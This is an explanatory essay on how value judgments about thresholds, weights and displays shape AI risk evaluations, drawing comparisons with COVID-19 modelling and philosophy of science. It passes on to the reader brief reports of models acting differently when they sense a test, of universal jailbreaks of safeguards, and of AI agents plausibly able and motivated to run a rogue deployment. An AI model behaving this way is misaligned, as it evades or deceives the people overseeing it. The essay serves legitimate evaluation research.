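# Hidden value judgments in how AI capability and risk evaluations are modelled and displayed

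## Where value judgments enter a model or an evaluation

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Companies, governments and independent laboratories run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to answer questions such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it cheats on the work people give it. People choose the situation to test, the level of ability that counts as dangerous, the weight of each score in the total and the shape of the chart, although the resulting percentages and charts look like measurements. Some of these choices are value judgments, which evidence alone does not settle because they depend on what matters and to whom. Epidemic modellers made similar choices during the COVID-19 pandemic, and governments acted on the results, often without seeing those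 choices.

A 2025 laboratory trial shows how the same evidence can support two conclusions. The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with very little lab experience and gave them eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. On the team's preregistered test, the difference was far from statistically significant (P = 0.759). Afterwards, the team fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and let the results on one inform the estimate for another. That model gave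 a 77.8% probability that AI access raises a novice's chance of finishing the core tasks, and an 85.5% probability that it helps with a typical task of this kind.

One careful reader can therefore conclude that the trial found no effect of AI on novices, and another that AI probably helped a little, without either making an arithmetical error. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives both readings, reporting no significant advantage from end to end and a higher success rate at 16 of 17 steps. In a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), one of the people who ran the trial says that caveats like these fit poorly with policymakers' wish for a clear yes or no.

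### Values, mistakes and bias

Accuracy, simplicity and breadth are epistemic values, which concern how good something is as knowledge. Ethical, social and political values, which philosophers call non-epistemic, concern what happens to people. A modeller applies an epistemic value when they prefer the simpler of two models because a short run of data is enough to estimate its few parameters. If they instead prefer the model that tends to overstate deaths, because they consider too few hospital beds a worse outcome than too many, they are applying a non-epistemic value.

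The distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic values is not sharp. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, acknowledges this and keeps the distinction mainly as a reminder of which goal a value serves in a given setting. Even accuracy is hard to classify, because how accurate an answer must be depends on what people will do with it and how long they can wait for it. Winsberg and Harvard (2024), in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, give the example of a climate modeller who leaves out carbon sinks and sources to have a cheaper model sooner.

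A value judgment differs from a mistake or a bias. If Hong and colleagues had miscounted the successes, a recount would correct the error. If an assessor had passed failing cell cultures in the hope of a striking result, that would be bias, and the trial guarded against it by not telling assessors which participants had used AI. Douglas closes her paper with the philosopher Carl Hempel's point that wanting a claim to be true is no argument for it. The values she defends bear on how much evidence to require before accepting a claim, given that the claim may be false. Value judgments and bias can be hard to tell apart from outside, since a lenient cut-off can produce the same table whether an evaluator chose it for good reasons or to please a client.

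### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, where each error has its own consequences. The term comes from Hempel (1965), but Rudner had already made the argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so someone has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Rudner's example, an inspector should be much more confident before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

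Statisticians make a value judgment whenever they pick a significance level, and Rudner quotes one who saw nothing sacred about the usual levels of 5%, 1% and 0.3%. In the laboratory trial's cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). Only the second difference is significant at the 5% level, but both are at the 10% level.

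Scientists could try to avoid this value judgment by reporting the probability of a hypothesis and letting somebody else decide whether to accept it. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of p already means accepting a hypothesis, that the probability is p. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics of Rudner's argument but offers a new argument for its conclusion in the case of scientists who advise policymakers.

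Douglas added that inductive risk arises well before the final verdict, in the choice of method and in the reading of raw data. Her best example is a two-year study of rats given dioxin, an industrial pollutant, which toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978 and regulators came to rely on heavily. Douglas compares three readings of the same liver slides. At the middle dose, the original team counted tumours in 20 of 50 rats. A pathologist working for the US Environmental Protection Agency counted 27 in 1980. In 1990, a panel of seven, assembled by a contractor at the paper industry's request, counted 9 and needed majority votes to reach that figure.

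A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, and regulators who trust the count will set looser limits. One who calls them all malignant will miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms, leading to stricter limits that cost industry money. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would have helped in principle, but the livers showed visible signs of poisoning at the two higher doses, so an experienced pathologist could tell which animals had received them. The reading also affected regulation, with Maine relaxing its dioxin rules after the 1990 count.

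Douglas argues that scientists can leave ethical values aside when the chance of error is negligible, or when an error would hurt nobody outside the field (her example is research on beams of atoms).

### The error-cost rule

Hempel distinguished four outcomes of any decision about a hypothesis: accepting it when it is true, accepting it when it is false, rejecting it when it is true, and rejecting it when it is false. He held that an adequate rule for accepting hypotheses requires first assigning a value to each outcome. For a hazard, deriving such a rule from those values takes only a few lines of algebra.

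Let p be the probability, on the evidence, that the hazard is present. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and count a correct verdict as costing nothing. An evaluator who treats the hazard as present is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of that course is (1 − p)F. An evaluator who treats it as absent is wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of pM. Treating the hazard as present is the cheaper course when

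(1 − p)F < pM

F < p(F + M)

p > F/(F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the decision threshold is a probability of 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Two evaluators who agree that the probability is 20% would therefore reach different decisions if one used the first threshold and the other used the second.

| | F | M | Line | Expected cost of "present" | Expected cost of "absent" | Verdict |
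|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Absent |
| Evaluator B | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | Present |

Both have read the evidence and reasoned correctly. Further research will lead them to agree only if it moves the probability below 0.1 or above 0.5.

The rule makes the strong assumptions that everyone accepts a single probability, that there are only two options, and that costs can be measured on one scale. The last is hard to satisfy when one cost is a late product and the other is deaths. The rule also minimises average cost, so someone who wanted above all to avoid the worst outcome would set a lower threshold.

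In the laboratory trial, evaluators must decide what counts as the hazard before they weigh misses against false alarms. If any help to novices counts, the probability is 77.8%, which is above both thresholds in the table. If the hazard is at least a doubling of novices' success at the core tasks, the probability is roughly 7%. That estimate is based on the published 95% interval, which runs from 0.69 to 2.35 times the internet group's success rate, and assumes a bell curve for the logarithm of the ratio. Evaluators A and B would both treat that hazard as absent, but someone who thought a miss twenty times as bad as a false alarm would treat it as present, because their threshold would be just under 5%.

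A conventional significance test does not follow this rule. It caps the false alarm rate when there is no effect, usually at 5%, and the miss rate then depends on the size of the study and of the effect. Active Site points out that only about 6% of participants finished the core tasks, so one or two lucky people could change the result.

Estimating F and M is harder than doing the algebra. A false alarm may delay a release or leave biologists with a model that refuses legitimate questions. Estimating the harm from a miss requires linking success in the laboratory to harm in the world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a future trial showing a fivefold uplift would be associated with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) would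 make expected harm the starting point for capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer or regulator calls for stronger safeguards against misuse.

### What an epidemic model takes in and puts out

A common kind of epidemic model divides a population into compartments. In the SEIR version, these are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and recovered, and the program moves people from one to the next in small time steps. If S of N people are susceptible and I are infectious, the number of new infections per day is β × S × I ÷ N, where β is the number of people one infectious person infects per day while everybody is still susceptible. Infectious people recover at a daily rate γ. The ratio β/γ is R0, the average number of people one case infects at the start of the epidemic. With β at 0.5 and γ at 0.2, R0 is 2.5 and the epidemic grows. If a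 modeller assumes that closing schools and offices cuts β to 0.18, the ratio falls to 0.9 and the modelled epidemic dies out.

The inputs are parameters such as β and γ, a starting number of cases, and assumptions about what governments and people will do. The outputs are curves of infections over time. Multiplying infections by the share of infected people who fall gravely ill or die gives similar curves for hospital beds and deaths, so the choice of share matters. Winsberg and Harvard describe a SEIR model by the biologist Carl Bergstrom with an infection fatality rate of 2%, two to four times the rate in an article he had co-written for *The New York Times*. Other things equal, the higher rate raises projected deaths by the same factor.

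Winsberg and Harvard liken models to subway maps, which leave out distances because passengers don't need them. Leaving things out creates what they call representational risk, the risk that a model is unfit for its user's purpose. End points are the outputs a user cares about. CovidSim, the Imperial College London model, estimated COVID-19 deaths and demand for health care under different restrictions, but not lost schooling. A minister who read only those results would see the benefits of a lockdown but few of its costs.

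Modellers can also choose how to treat uncertainty. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* (Thorén and Gerlee, 2024) observes that they can enter a best guess, a range or a deliberately extreme value for a parameter that nobody knows well. The interval around the final curve reflects only the uncertainties that the modeller included. Thorén and Gerlee give the example of forecasts that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collected from many research groups. The groups used the same data but reported very different degrees of certainty because their models differed.

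### What a frontier evaluation consists of

An evaluation of a frontier model is closer to an experiment than to a simulation. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests reading an evaluation as a biologist reads a paper, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports.

Evaluators usually begin with a threat, such as a novice who wants to make a virus, and turn it into tasks. They then choose a model, a baseline, a scoring rule and an elicitation method (the prompts, tools, time and attempts intended to bring out the model's best performance). In the laboratory trial, the models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers, and the baseline was people who had only the internet. To pass the cell-culture task, a participant had to carry human cells through three successive transfers with more than 85% of them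 viable. One transfer with more than 70% viable counted only as a milestone.

Most evaluations are quicker than a laboratory trial. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) adopts a definition of a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric of performance on a task. A familiar example is a bank of exam questions with a percentage score. In red-teaming, people or programs attack a model's safeguards to see whether they break. Results from one method need not carry over to another. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but the trial found a smaller effect in the laboratory than many experts had expected. The users may be part of the explanation. About 40% of participants never uploaded an image for the models to examine, so the trial measured people's skill with the models as well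 as the models themselves.

Evaluators choose what to compare a model with, just as they choose the tasks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes many company frameworks for comparing a new model with earlier AI models instead of with people working without AI, because each new model can then look acceptable while the danger grows. The frameworks also tend not to specify whether the attacker is assumed to be a novice or an expert. Some hazards don't even have an agreed test. For example, Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control from people.

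### Reports, scorecards and dashboards

AI developers publish a model's test results and their own conclusions in system cards. The readers are mostly specialists, such as company staff who decide on releases, regulators, and outside researchers who want to check the reasoning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) checks the reasoning in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The card reports evaluation awareness, meaning that the model internally treats a situation as a test and acts on it, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The 43% is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher on a scale of 1 to 10. Anthropic chose that cut-off because scores of 6 and above tie the awareness to something the model did. A reader who cares about awareness itself would want to count some of the lower scores too.

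Outside evaluators also write reports. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are giving them more work, while doubts persist about the science and the evaluators' independence. Developers themselves read these reports, and the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* reviews the public evidence of how companies respond.

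A scorecard is a table that grades models or companies on several criteria, often with one overall grade. It suits people who have to compare companies and will not read a dozen safety policies, such as legislators' staff, journalists and investors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' policies in percentages and shows the weight of each item. One developer scored 24% under the heading on putting risk tolerance into practice, which has a 65% weight within its section.

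Dashboards, which are regularly updated pages of charts or rankings, probably have the widest and most hurried readership, including reporters, customers choosing a model, and curious members of the public. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* held 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks in late 2026. Under chemical misuse, its front page lists the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards as 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Visitors can quickly see which model did better, but they have to read further to learn what counts as a break and how much harm one would cause.

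### Four entry points and three views

Choices enter epidemic models and AI evaluations at four points. The scenario is the assumed conditions of a model run or test, and changing it can change the result substantially. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked at a computer instead of a laboratory bench, and AI access raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The threshold is the cutoff used to turn a quantity into a verdict, such as 5% significance, 85% living cells or a level of ability that triggers safeguards. The weight is the importance given to each result when several are combined into one. For example, the main measure in Active Site's trial gave no credit for finishing two of the three core tasks. The display is how the result is presented to readers, including its axes, colours and error bars, and it affects which differences they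 notice.

There are broadly three views of what evaluators should do about such choices. One is that they should report only the facts, including the uncertainty, and leave the values to the people accountable for the decision. Another is that they should err on the side of caution when missing a danger would be much worse than raising a false alarm. The third is that they should openly state the values behind their choices and settle them with the public, who will live with the consequences.

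## The case for reporting facts and leaving values to others

Rudner's argument assumes that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher at Princeton, replied that they should instead work out how probable a hypothesis is on the evidence and give that number to the people who have to act on it.

### One probability for many users

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, imagines a scientist who has tested a sample of polio vaccine and must say whether the whole batch is free of live virus. A physician about to inoculate a child needs to be much surer of this than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey. Suppose the probability of contamination is 1%. If the physician thinks using a bad batch is 999 times as bad as discarding a good one, the threshold that minimizes expected loss is 1/(1 + 999), or 0.1%. The probability is above that,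 so the physician should refuse the vaccine. A vet who puts the ratio at 19 has a threshold of 5% and should use it.

A scientist therefore misleads the physician by declaring the batch safe, or the vet by declaring it unsafe. The strictest user's standard would be wrong for everybody with less at stake. But the physician and the vet can both use the figure of 1%. Jeffrey thought the problem was even worse for general scientific laws, which people rely on in many different decisions where errors vary in seriousness.

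AI evaluations have similarly mixed audiences. A developer may use a test result to decide whether to add safeguards, while a university may use the same result to decide whether to give its biology students access to the model. The label "dangerous" could be right for only one of them.

Jeffrey acknowledged two weaknesses in his proposal. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and it looks little like ordinary science, where textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

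### Hedging until the claim is safe

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) does not rely on exact probabilities. Betz grants that anyone who has to give a plain answer under uncertainty must choose which errors to risk, but he denies that scientists have to give plain answers. They can report a range, repeat the analysis with several models, or make the claim conditional on a stated error rate. In the dioxin study, for instance, a toxicologist could have reported that between 9 and 27 of the 50 rats at the middle dose had tumours, depending on who read the slides.

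Betz argues that scientists should weaken a claim until it is as secure as the facts everybody already relies on, such as that coal burns or that plutonium is toxic. He calls such claims established beyond reasonable doubt. They could still be false, but no sensible minister plans for that possibility. If the evidence is very poor, scientists may only be able to say that nobody knows what a policy would do.

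Betz acknowledges that even if scientists can avoid value judgments, it does not follow that they should. He thinks they should, for democratic reasons. Governments act on scientific findings, so unelected experts who build their own values into those findings help to set society's goals. Bright (2017), in *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, finds a related argument in the work of the American sociologist W.E.B. Du Bois. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'*, adds that value-free findings respect the autonomy of the people who use them and help to preserve public trust. He asks scientists only to minimise the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims, which is easier to defend than asking them to exclude those values entirely.

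### "Scientists advise, politicians decide"

During the pandemic, British ministers often said that they were "following the science". Their scientific advisers responded that scientists advise and politicians decide. Bradley and Roussos, in *Following the Science*, agree with the advisers, and suspect that ministers were partly trying to avoid responsibility for decisions that might turn out badly. Epidemiologists can estimate how many deaths closing schools for a month would prevent, and education researchers can estimate how much learning students would lose, but neither estimate settles whether preventing those deaths is worth the lost learning.

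In practice, the division of labour was less clear. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) looked almost entirely at physical health, so its recommendations held only if public health was the sole concern. SAGE still recommended some policies directly, including school closures. Scientists can leave value judgments to politicians only if the politicians provide them, and Bradley and Roussos found no evidence that COBR, the government's emergency committee, had told the scientists how to weigh health against other goods. Either nobody weighed them or the scientists did so themselves, which Bradley and Roussos call democratically inappropriate. The government also never disclosed what monetary value it placed on reducing a person's risk of death.

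### Report 9 and the climate panel's remedy

Reporting only the facts is also hard when the facts come from a model. In March 2020, Imperial College's Report 9 presented projections from a model called CovidSim. It predicted "approximately 510,000 deaths" in Great Britain from an epidemic without restrictions. Nguyen (2024), in *Confidence in Covid-19 models*, objects that Report 9 presented a fact about the model as a fact about the country. CovidSim had no care homes or essential workers, and its simulated people did not decide whether to wear masks. Report 9 varied uncertain inputs such as R0, but it did not discuss how far the real epidemic might differ from the model even if all the inputs were right.

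The government's website warned that the results were illustrative and not a forecast. Nguyen finds the warning inadequate because it gave ministers no indication of how uncertain the numbers were or in which direction they might be wrong. SAGE's modelling group drew on four papers, including Report 9, for a consensus statement that used words such as "likely" and "plausibly". Nguyen considers this an improvement, but the group did not define the words or explain how it combined the models.

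His remedy comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. IPCC authors use two scales. Likelihood is a band of probability, with "likely" meaning 66–100% and "very likely" 90–100%. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the quality of the evidence and how well different lines of evidence agree. Experts use these confidence grades to express how far they trust a finding, whereas confidence intervals, such as those on METR's chart of the length of task that AI models can complete, are calculated.

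In the panel's fifth assessment, for example, the central 90% of climate model results under a high-emissions scenario ranged from 2.6 to 4.8°C of warming by the end of the century. The panel knew that the models shared simplifications and biases, so it called this range "likely" instead of "very likely". That allowed up to a 34% chance that actual warming would fall outside the range, compared with 10% in the models.

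The same treatment would change Report 9's figure of 510,000 deaths. CovidSim gave 410,000 to 550,000 deaths over two years as R0 varied from 2.0 to 2.6. A version in the IPCC's style might read:

> CovidSim projects 410,000 to 550,000 deaths in Great Britain over two years if the government imposes no restrictions. The model leaves out care homes and the effects of overwhelmed hospitals, which would raise the toll, and people's own precautions, which would lower it. Allowing for these, we expect 250,000 to 750,000 deaths. We have medium confidence in this range because we know little about the virus and have not tested the model against it.

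The wider range and the confidence grade are only illustrations, and Report 9 was best placed to supply real ones. The rewritten version gives no likelihood because the IPCC's guidance reserves likelihoods for findings with high or very high confidence.

Nguyen considers two objections to his proposal. The first is that modellers in March 2020 had no time for it. He answers that it required no new data or computing, only a frank account of the limits of a model the team already knew from work on influenza. The second is that expert judgment makes the advice subjective. Nguyen replies that a raw model output can be reproducible but inaccurate. Statistical methods can correct a model by comparing its past output with observations, but the data they need did not exist at the time.

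Bradley and Roussos likewise want scientists to attach confidence to ranges of R, the number of people each case infects. A best estimate of 1.1 might deserve low confidence, while a range of 1 to 1.2 might deserve medium or high confidence. They also warn against reporting only the worst plausible value. The worst case is the same whether the plausible values of R run from 1 to 3 or from 2 to 3, but the epidemic might barely grow in the first case and will grow fast in the second.

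### What AI evaluators say their job is

The AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, says it aims to inform governments "so they can keep the public safe". In December 2025 it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the findings are "not intended to make policy recommendations" but give decision makers data on what the systems can do. The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write to inform policymakers, also makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian government's page on the 2026 edition. The democratic argument fits these bodies well. The institute has a little over 100 technical staff, and nobody has authorised them to decide how much biological risk the country should accept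 in return for faster medical research.

But even a purely factual summary involves choosing what to emphasise. The government's announcement reports that the institute's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, which it calls a roughly 40-fold improvement. It also reports that the testers could get past every system's safeguards in some way. Both statements are factual, but a minister worried about casual misuse would find the announcement more reassuring than one worried about determined attackers.

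METR, a nonprofit, says it informs the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers several leading companies, METR's staff say they tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. That may have been prudent, but it gave less help to readers who wanted to know which company was safest. Some of METR's work also goes beyond reporting facts. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that the risk is very low and recommends ways to reduce that risk.

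### The judgments that remain

Rudner objected that reporting a probability already means accepting a hypothesis. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's point among the most serious objections to his view and allowed that the difficulties might be fatal to it. An evaluator has to report some number, so Jeffrey's reply is of little use to them.

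Douglas argues that somebody must still judge whether a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough, and that this judgment depends on the consequences of error. Betz replies that a sufficiently weak statement carries no practical risk of error. Betz is right, but such a statement can be useless. For example, the statement that an AI model might possibly help someone make a virus is beyond reasonable doubt, but no official could use it to plan. A stronger statement is more useful but also more likely to be wrong, so evaluators have to judge how much risk of error their readers would accept for a more informative answer.

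METR's *Progress Report* (2026), for example, summarises METR's finding that AI agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge. A reader would worry less if the report had said "possibly" and more if it had said "probably".

Steele's argument about science advisers rests partly on the form in which they have to communicate their results, which can force a value judgment. On the IPCC's likelihood scale, for example, "about as likely as not" covers 33–66% and "likely" covers 66–100%. An expert who thinks the probability of some outcome is between 60% and 75%, but has to use one of these terms, must round up or down and could reasonably ask which mistake would do more harm.

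Another objection, from the philosopher Eric Winsberg, is that climate scientists' probabilities depend on decades of modelling choices, many influenced by social values in ways nobody can now disentangle. Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, replies that many such choices have practical causes, such as a team already having code for one process but not another. She adds that broad categories remove much of the influence of values, because a different choice of model would nearly always change a precise probability but would less often move a finding from "likely" to "very likely".

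The error-cost rule shows when this reply works. In Active Site's laboratory trial, one statistical model gave a 77.8% probability that AI helps novices to finish the core tasks. Suppose other reasonable models gave anything from 70% to 90%. Readers with thresholds of 10% or 50% would treat the hazard as present whichever model the team used. The choice of model would matter only to readers with thresholds within that range, such as someone who considers a false alarm four times as bad as a miss and so has a threshold of 80%. The remaining judgments are therefore harmless if evaluators can say how far other reasonable choices would move the result and the whole range falls on one side of the thresholds readers use.

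Those conditions are harder to meet for severe and unlikely harms. The trial implies a probability of roughly 7% that AI at least doubles novices' success. If reasonable alternative analyses gave estimates from 3% to 12%, a reader with a threshold of 5% would need to know which estimate to believe before deciding what to do. For hazards without an agreed test, such as an AI system trying to seize control, nobody can put credible limits on the range of estimates. Parker herself accepts that using broad categories does not answer Douglas's objection, because somebody still has to decide that the category is accurate enough.

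According to *Inductive Risk*, the argument from error costs counts against value-free science mainly when a claim has foreseeable practical consequences and when withholding judgment or deferring to others is undesirable. An evaluator who can wait for a larger trial can leave the question open, but may not have that option if the report is due before a model's release date.

Choosing what to study is also a value judgment. Defenders of Jeffrey's view can accept this because, as Parker explains, they claim only that values should not affect how scientists assess the evidence. An evaluator can state the question beside the answer, or answer more than one question and let readers decide which matters.

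Readers with little time may still want a verdict. Some critics of the value-free ideal think policymakers will ignore heavily qualified advice or make worse decisions with it. Betz takes this worry seriously but notes that the critics he cites give no detailed evidence for it. Evaluators could partly meet the need with conditional verdicts, such as "add safeguards if you think a miss is at least nine times as bad as a false alarm", which would leave the choice of ratio to policymakers.

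In AI, however, the person choosing the ratio often works for the developer. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that the AI Security Institute's findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". The democratic argument supports leaving value judgments to elected governments and bodies accountable to them, but not to a company that earns money from the release.

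## The case for caution, and how danger thresholds are set

Evaluators who report only the facts treat a missed danger and a false alarm alike, and leave others to weigh them. Supporters of a precautionary approach think evaluators should lean towards treating a hazard as present when missing it could kill very large numbers of people and the harm could not be undone. They also think developers should have to show that a model is safe, rather than regulators having to show that it is dangerous.

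In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments adopted the weaker principle that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The principle does not settle who must prove what, or how strong the proof must be. AI developers face both questions when they set capability thresholds.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

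The error-cost rule already favours caution when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. But it compares only two courses of action, and a developer can often take a third, which is to wait and learn more. In a 1974 paper on developing wild land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that the chance to learn makes irreversible steps less attractive than they look when that chance is ignored.

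Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Releasing a safe model is worth 10 units, releasing a dangerous one is worth −60, and withholding the model is worth 0. Releasing it today has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, so release is better than withholding. Now suppose that another month of testing would establish whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the value by 1 unit. The developer would then release the model only if it was safe, and the expected value would be 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. Waiting is therefore much better than releasing today, even though releasing today has a positive expected value.

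The result changes if the developer can withdraw the model. If it could withdraw a dangerous model after a month, with only a tenth of the damage done, releasing today would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 8.4, slightly more than waiting. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Even on a server, withdrawal helps only if the harm builds up slowly, because a user who has learned how to make a virus keeps that knowledge.

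The argument also assumes that the developer will learn something by waiting. If another month of tests would leave the developer just as unsure, the delay has a downside and no benefit.

### The burden of proof

Anthropic's voluntary safety framework is an example of putting the burden on the developer. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from its capability thresholds. Under the May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model with its standard safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from those thresholds. Otherwise it needed a stronger set, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), so doubt counted in favour of more protection.

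A developer can fail to show that a model is safe even if it is. METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. This is different from finding that the risk was high. A neutral reader would remain unsure how high the risk was, while someone who puts the burden of proof on the developer would say that Anthropic had not yet met it. METR could publish its verdict but had no power to act on it.

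When the acceptable risk is tiny, testing alone can rarely show that a model is safe enough. If none of n novices makes a virus, the highest success rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/n. To show that fewer than one novice in 10,000 could succeed, a team would need about 30,000 participants with no successes, whereas Active Site recruited 153. Developers therefore have to argue from safeguards and from how an attack would unfold, and somebody has to decide when the argument is good enough. Anthropic concedes that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

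### Germany's limit of 50

Officials who set pandemic thresholds faced the same problem in a simpler setting, because they could count cases. Germany's best-known limit was 50 new cases per 100,000 people in seven days. On 6 May 2020, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of the 16 states agreed to ease the first lockdown, provided that any district above that limit brought back restrictions. If the cases came from a single place, such as a care home, the district could limit the restrictions to that place.

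Officials tied the number to the capacity of local health offices, whose staff phoned infected people and traced their contacts. In April the same leaders had agreed on at least one tracing team of five for every 20,000 residents. A district of 100,000 people would then have 25 tracers, so 50 cases a week would mean two for each tracer. At some higher case rate the offices would fall behind, contacts would pass on the virus before anyone called them, and only broader restrictions would slow its spread. In late October 2020, with the national figure approaching 100, Merkel said that the offices could no longer tell where 75% of infections had come from.

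The limit of 50 combined a factual question about how many cases a health office can trace with a value judgment about whether to close restaurants or accept more infections once tracing fails. The answer to the factual question changes if the office hires more people.

The limit soon changed. In November 2020, parliament wrote 50 into the Infection Protection Act, along with a lower threshold of 35. In February 2021, with a more contagious variant spreading, the leaders made 35 the condition for reopening shops. Three weeks later, they allowed limited reopening at up to 100. In April, parliament made 100 the trigger for a federal "emergency brake" of curfews and closures, with schools closing at 165. In September 2021, after most adults had had the chance to get vaccinated, parliament replaced cases with hospital admissions as the main measure.

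Vaccination explains the last revision well, since the same number of cases now put fewer people in hospital. The move from 35 to 100 is much harder to explain by the original reasoning, because tracing capacity had not tripled in three weeks. It looks more like a decision to give more weight to the harm done by closure. That decision may have been reasonable, but people who still thought the threshold measured tracing capacity would not have noticed it.

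### The American map of February 2022

On 25 February 2022, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its threshold overnight, which makes the effect of the rule easy to separate from the course of the epidemic. Until then, its map had rated each county's transmission by weekly new cases per 100,000 people and the percentage of tests that were positive, using whichever measure gave the higher level. A county was "high" from 100 cases or 10%, "substantial" from 50 cases or 8%, "moderate" from 10 cases or 5%, and "low" below that. At the two upper levels, the CDC advised everybody to wear masks in indoor public places.

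The new Community Levels gave most of the weight to hospitals. They combined weekly cases with new COVID-19 hospital admissions per 100,000 people in a week and the share of staffed beds that COVID-19 patients occupied:

| Weekly cases per 100,000 | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | Admissions under 10 and beds under 10% | Admissions 10–19.9 or beds 10–14.9% | Admissions 20 or more, or beds 15% or more |
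| 200 or more | Not possible | Admissions under 10 and beds under 10% | Admissions 10 or more, or beds 10% or more |

A county with 150 weekly cases and 6 weekly admissions per 100,000 people, and 4% of its beds occupied, went from "high" to "low" the day the rule changed, even though the virus was no less common. Many places were in a similar position, since the country was reporting about 75,000 cases a day, or roughly 160 per 100,000 people a week. Under the old rule, roughly 95% of counties had substantial or high transmission, the levels at which the CDC advised masks. Under the new one, about 37% of counties were "high", which was now the only level at which the CDC advised masks for everybody.

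The CDC had a good factual reason for the change, because vaccines and earlier infections had weakened the link between infection and serious illness. But it had also changed its goal, from limiting infections to limiting severe illness and pressure on hospitals. For someone with a weak immune system, the chance of meeting an infected person in a shop was the same as before, even though the colour on the map had gone from red to green. The CDC told people at high risk to ask their doctors about masks at the medium level, and it kept the old transmission levels for use in health-care facilities. The same county therefore had different ratings on two official maps, each suited to a different purpose.

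### How developers word their thresholds

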